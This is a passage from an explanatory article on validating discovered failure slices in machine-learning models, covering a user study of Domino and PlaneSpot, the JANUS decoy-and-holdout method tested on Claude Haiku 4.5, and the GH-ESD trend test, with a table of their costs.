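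### A user study of discovered slices

In *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023) tested whether people draw correct conclusions from discovered slices. They trained a ResNet-18, a fairly small image network, to recognise objects in COCO, a dataset of everyday photographs. They chose airplanes, trains, giraffes, skis and broccoli for the study. Each search covered only photographs that contained the object, so every error was a missed object.

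For each object, the researchers took four sets of images from Domino, four from PlaneSpot and four drawn at random from the network's errors, making 60 sets in total. PlaneSpot resembles Domino, but it clusters the network's own features together with its confidence. Fifteen participants each saw 12 sets of 20 images, without knowing which method had produced them. For each set, they described one group on which the network seemed to do badly and selected the images that matched their description. Three people saw each set, which gave 180 hypotheses.

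To check a hypothesis, Johnson and colleagues ranked photographs of the object by their CLIP similarity to the description and labelled up to 40 that matched. They found at least 15 matches for 136 of the 180 hypotheses. They counted a hypothesis as correct if the network's accuracy was at least 20 points lower on the matches than on 100 photographs retrieved by the object's name.

The researchers also tried two other checks. One compared the same matches with all photographs of the object. The other made that comparison with images that CLIP found closer to the description than to the object's name. The table shows the share of hypotheses that were correct:

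| Source of images | Main check | Compared with all photographs | Different retrieval method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random errors | 35% | 20% | 48% |
| PlaneSpot | 49% | 41% | 67% |
| Domino | 73% | 53% | 89% |

In all three checks, only Domino was significantly better than random errors. Even so, more than a quarter of its hypotheses were wrong in the main check and almost half in the strictest one.

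The rates vary so much because CLIP doesn't retrieve a representative sample. The network recognised broccoli in 88% of the photographs retrieved by name, but only 58% of all broccoli photographs. In a small test with five descriptions, its accuracy on matching images was 47% with one retrieval method and 30% with the other. That 17-point difference is almost as large as the gap that defined a correct hypothesis.

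Participants found the Domino and PlaneSpot sets easier to describe than random errors. On average, about 13 of the 20 images matched their description, compared with 9 for random errors. But within the Domino and PlaneSpot sets, the number of matching images was almost uncorrelated with whether a hypothesis was correct (rank correlation 0.06). When at least 15 images matched, 60% of the hypotheses were correct, compared with 61% overall. This comparison included only about 85 hypotheses, enough to rule out a strong relationship but not a weak one.

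All three viewers gave equivalent descriptions for only 25% of the 40 Domino and PlaneSpot sets, and all three descriptions differed for 30%. One set they agreed on showed broccoli on pizza. Descriptions counted as equivalent if either of two annotators said they were, so the true level of agreement may be lower.

More recent work still values uniform slices. Konforti and colleagues evaluate CB-SLICE by how many members of each slice come from the same known failing subgroup, and argue that small, uniform slices can separate distinct problems within a broad one. This evaluation makes sense on a benchmark where the failing subgroups are already known, but on a new model, a uniform slice could still lead to a false description.

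The study's participants were computer science students, and doctors looking at X-rays might do better or worse. The study used one dataset and an older type of network trained on only 15% of the images. The images used to check hypotheses came from the same pool that Domino and PlaneSpot had searched, so the check did not fully remove selection bias. The same problem affected the random errors, so the comparison between methods is more reliable than the individual rates.

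### Decoys that show what chance can produce

Repantis, Gawde and Singh (2026), in *Measurement Under Selection*, propose a check called JANUS for patterns in a language model's errors. It compares proposed patterns with artificial ones that can only be due to chance:

1. List yes-or-no properties of the test questions, such as "the question is long", and divide the questions into a discovery set and a holdout set.
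2. For each property, calculate the *lift* in the discovery set, which is the error rate with the property minus the error rate without it.
3. Make decoys by picking a property at random and shuffling its yes and no values among the questions. The errors stay where they are.
4. Use the decoys to set a minimum size for the lift, and keep the properties that reach it.
5. Report a property only if its lift in the holdout set has the same sign and is at least 10 percentage points.

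A decoy has as many yes answers as the property it came from, but no real connection to the errors. Suppose there are L real properties and K decoys, and at some threshold R properties and D decoys pass. The estimated share of false findings is

(L/K) × D / R.

Suppose 5 of 10 properties and 8 of 200 decoys pass the threshold. Chance would account for about 10 × 8/200 = 0.4 of the 5 findings, or 8%. JANUS uses the lowest threshold that keeps this estimate at 10% or less.

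Repantis and colleagues emphasise that this is an estimate and doesn't guarantee a false discovery rate of 10%. To see how often JANUS reports a pattern when none exists, they shuffled the errors themselves and repeated the audit 50,000 times. They also planted a single real pattern in simulated data to find out how large it had to be for JANUS to report it 80% of the time. The table includes their results for Claude Haiku 4.5 on three sets of questions:

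| Questions | Error rate | Properties tested | Properties confirmed | Chance of a false report with shuffled errors | Gap found 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 160 table lookups | 36% | 10 | 6 | 3.3% | 36–37 points |
| 150 from MuSiQue | 44% | 7 | 0 | 2.6% | 36–37 points |
| 115 from LongBench v2 | 51% | 41 | 0 | 8.5% | 46–47 points |

The researchers wrote the table lookup questions so that some required three steps instead of one. The model got 65% of the three-step questions wrong, compared with 7.5% of the others. Five of the six confirmed properties involved the three-step lookups, so they amount to one finding. The sixth was having the needed rows near the end of the tables, where the model's error rate was lower.

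JANUS confirmed no failing subgroups on the two public benchmarks, MuSiQue and LongBench v2. But SliceLine, which searches combinations of recorded properties for large groups with many errors, found groups with error rates of 55% to 57% on MuSiQue and 85% to 93% on LongBench. In one LongBench group with a 93% error rate, the documents were short, the questions shared many words with the documents, and the density of names was low.

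Part of that description had already failed to replicate in a separate analysis of LongBench. Questions with a high density of names had an error rate 36 points lower than the rest in the discovery set, but only 5 points lower in the holdout set. The whole SliceLine group could still be real, because the combination could matter even if one part of it doesn't, but a developer would need new questions to find out.

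The lack of confirmed patterns also doesn't show that the model's errors are random. If a property really raised the error rate by 10 points, JANUS would confirm it less than 4% of the time with samples this small.

The decoys also had no clear advantage over a standard method. The *Benjamini–Hochberg* procedure sorts the p-values of L tests, finds the largest rank r at which the p-value is at most qr/L, and accepts the r smallest. With q = 0.10 and the same holdout check, it confirmed the same six properties and none on the public benchmarks. The procedure's chance of a false report was 1.4% to 1.6%. In a paired experiment, raising the number of decoys from 100 to 1,000 cut the decoy method's chance of a false report on LongBench from 8.4% to 3.7%.

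JANUS requires properties chosen without looking at the errors in either set, so a developer who wants to test a cluster from a slice search needs to run that search on a third set of examples.

### Whether errors rise with the strength of a match

A description such as "a bicycle partly hidden by a person" can fit an image more or less well. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) reasoned in *GH-ESD* that if a description identifies a real weakness, errors should become more common as the fit gets closer. In their method, a language model proposes descriptions, and a vision-language model scores how well each object fits them on a scale from 0 to 1.

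GH-ESD keeps the objects that score above 0.5 and sorts them by score. It then slides a window along the list, fits a straight line to the errors in each window, and takes the steepest upward slope. If that slope exceeds 0.2, the description passes. The method rejected "very distant cars" because the errors had no consistent trend.

Taking the steepest slope is another search for an extreme value. The paper's example of a smallest permitted window is five objects. If their scores are 0.90, 0.91, 0.92, 0.93 and 0.94, and the model is wrong only on the last one, the slope is 20, a hundred times the threshold of 0.2. Larger windows are more stable, but still not stable enough. With 50 objects spread evenly between 0.5 and 1 and a random error rate of 10%, the slope in a single window would exceed the threshold about a quarter of the time.

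A second, safer version of the test requires the rank correlation between scores and errors to be at least 0.5 and statistically significant. Zhang and colleagues report that its results remained stable after a Benjamini–Hochberg correction. The correlation test had an F1 score of 0.78, compared with 0.77 for the slope test. The slope test improved F1 by an average of 3.7% over requiring only a high error rate.

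The benchmark behind these figures probably makes false findings look less common than they are. Experts defined 42 failing subgroups, half in object detection and half in object outlining. The researchers then replaced the model's output with the correct answer everywhere outside those subgroups, which removed the scattered errors that can produce a trend by chance.

The trend test can also miss a real failure. If a model misses 40% of stop signs in snow and 10% elsewhere, but every snowy photograph scores close to 0.99, there is no trend among the high scores. Comparing the error rates in snow and elsewhere would reveal the problem.

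### What the checks cost

| Check | Main cost | False findings that can pass |
|---|---|---|
| Correction for the number of tests | Computing time only | Groups formed using the errors, and real gaps that look too large |
| New examples that fit the description | Finding and labelling examples for every description | Chance results when there are many descriptions, and bias in how the examples were found |
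| Decoys and a holdout set | A list of properties fixed in advance, and fewer examples for discovery | Chance patterns, especially with few decoys |
| Trend test | A model's score for every object and description | Steep slopes in small windows, and other difficulties that rise with the score |

Computing GH-ESD scores takes about 10 seconds per 1,000 images on one graphics processor. Decoys take even less computation, because shuffling a list requires no new output from the model.

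Collecting new examples usually takes the most work. If the normal error rate is 10%, a developer needs roughly 24 examples from a subgroup to have an 80% chance of detecting a true error rate of 30%, and roughly 315 to detect 15%. If the subgroup makes up 1% of the data, the developer would have to look through about 31,500 randomly sampled images to find 315 members. Retrieving likely matches with CLIP takes far less work, but it reintroduces the bias that Johnson's team found.

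Testing the model on new examples from a subgroup can confirm a failure whether the subgroup's embeddings are isolated or mixed with others, because the test doesn't depend on where the embeddings lie. The test can't reveal merged subgroups that cause no errors on the current labels.

None of these checks proves that the named property causes the errors. A model might do badly on snowy photographs because they are dark, in which case adding bright snow scenes to the training set would not help much. Testing the cause means changing the property while keeping the rest of the image the same, as Mansouri did by pasting the same birds onto new backgrounds.
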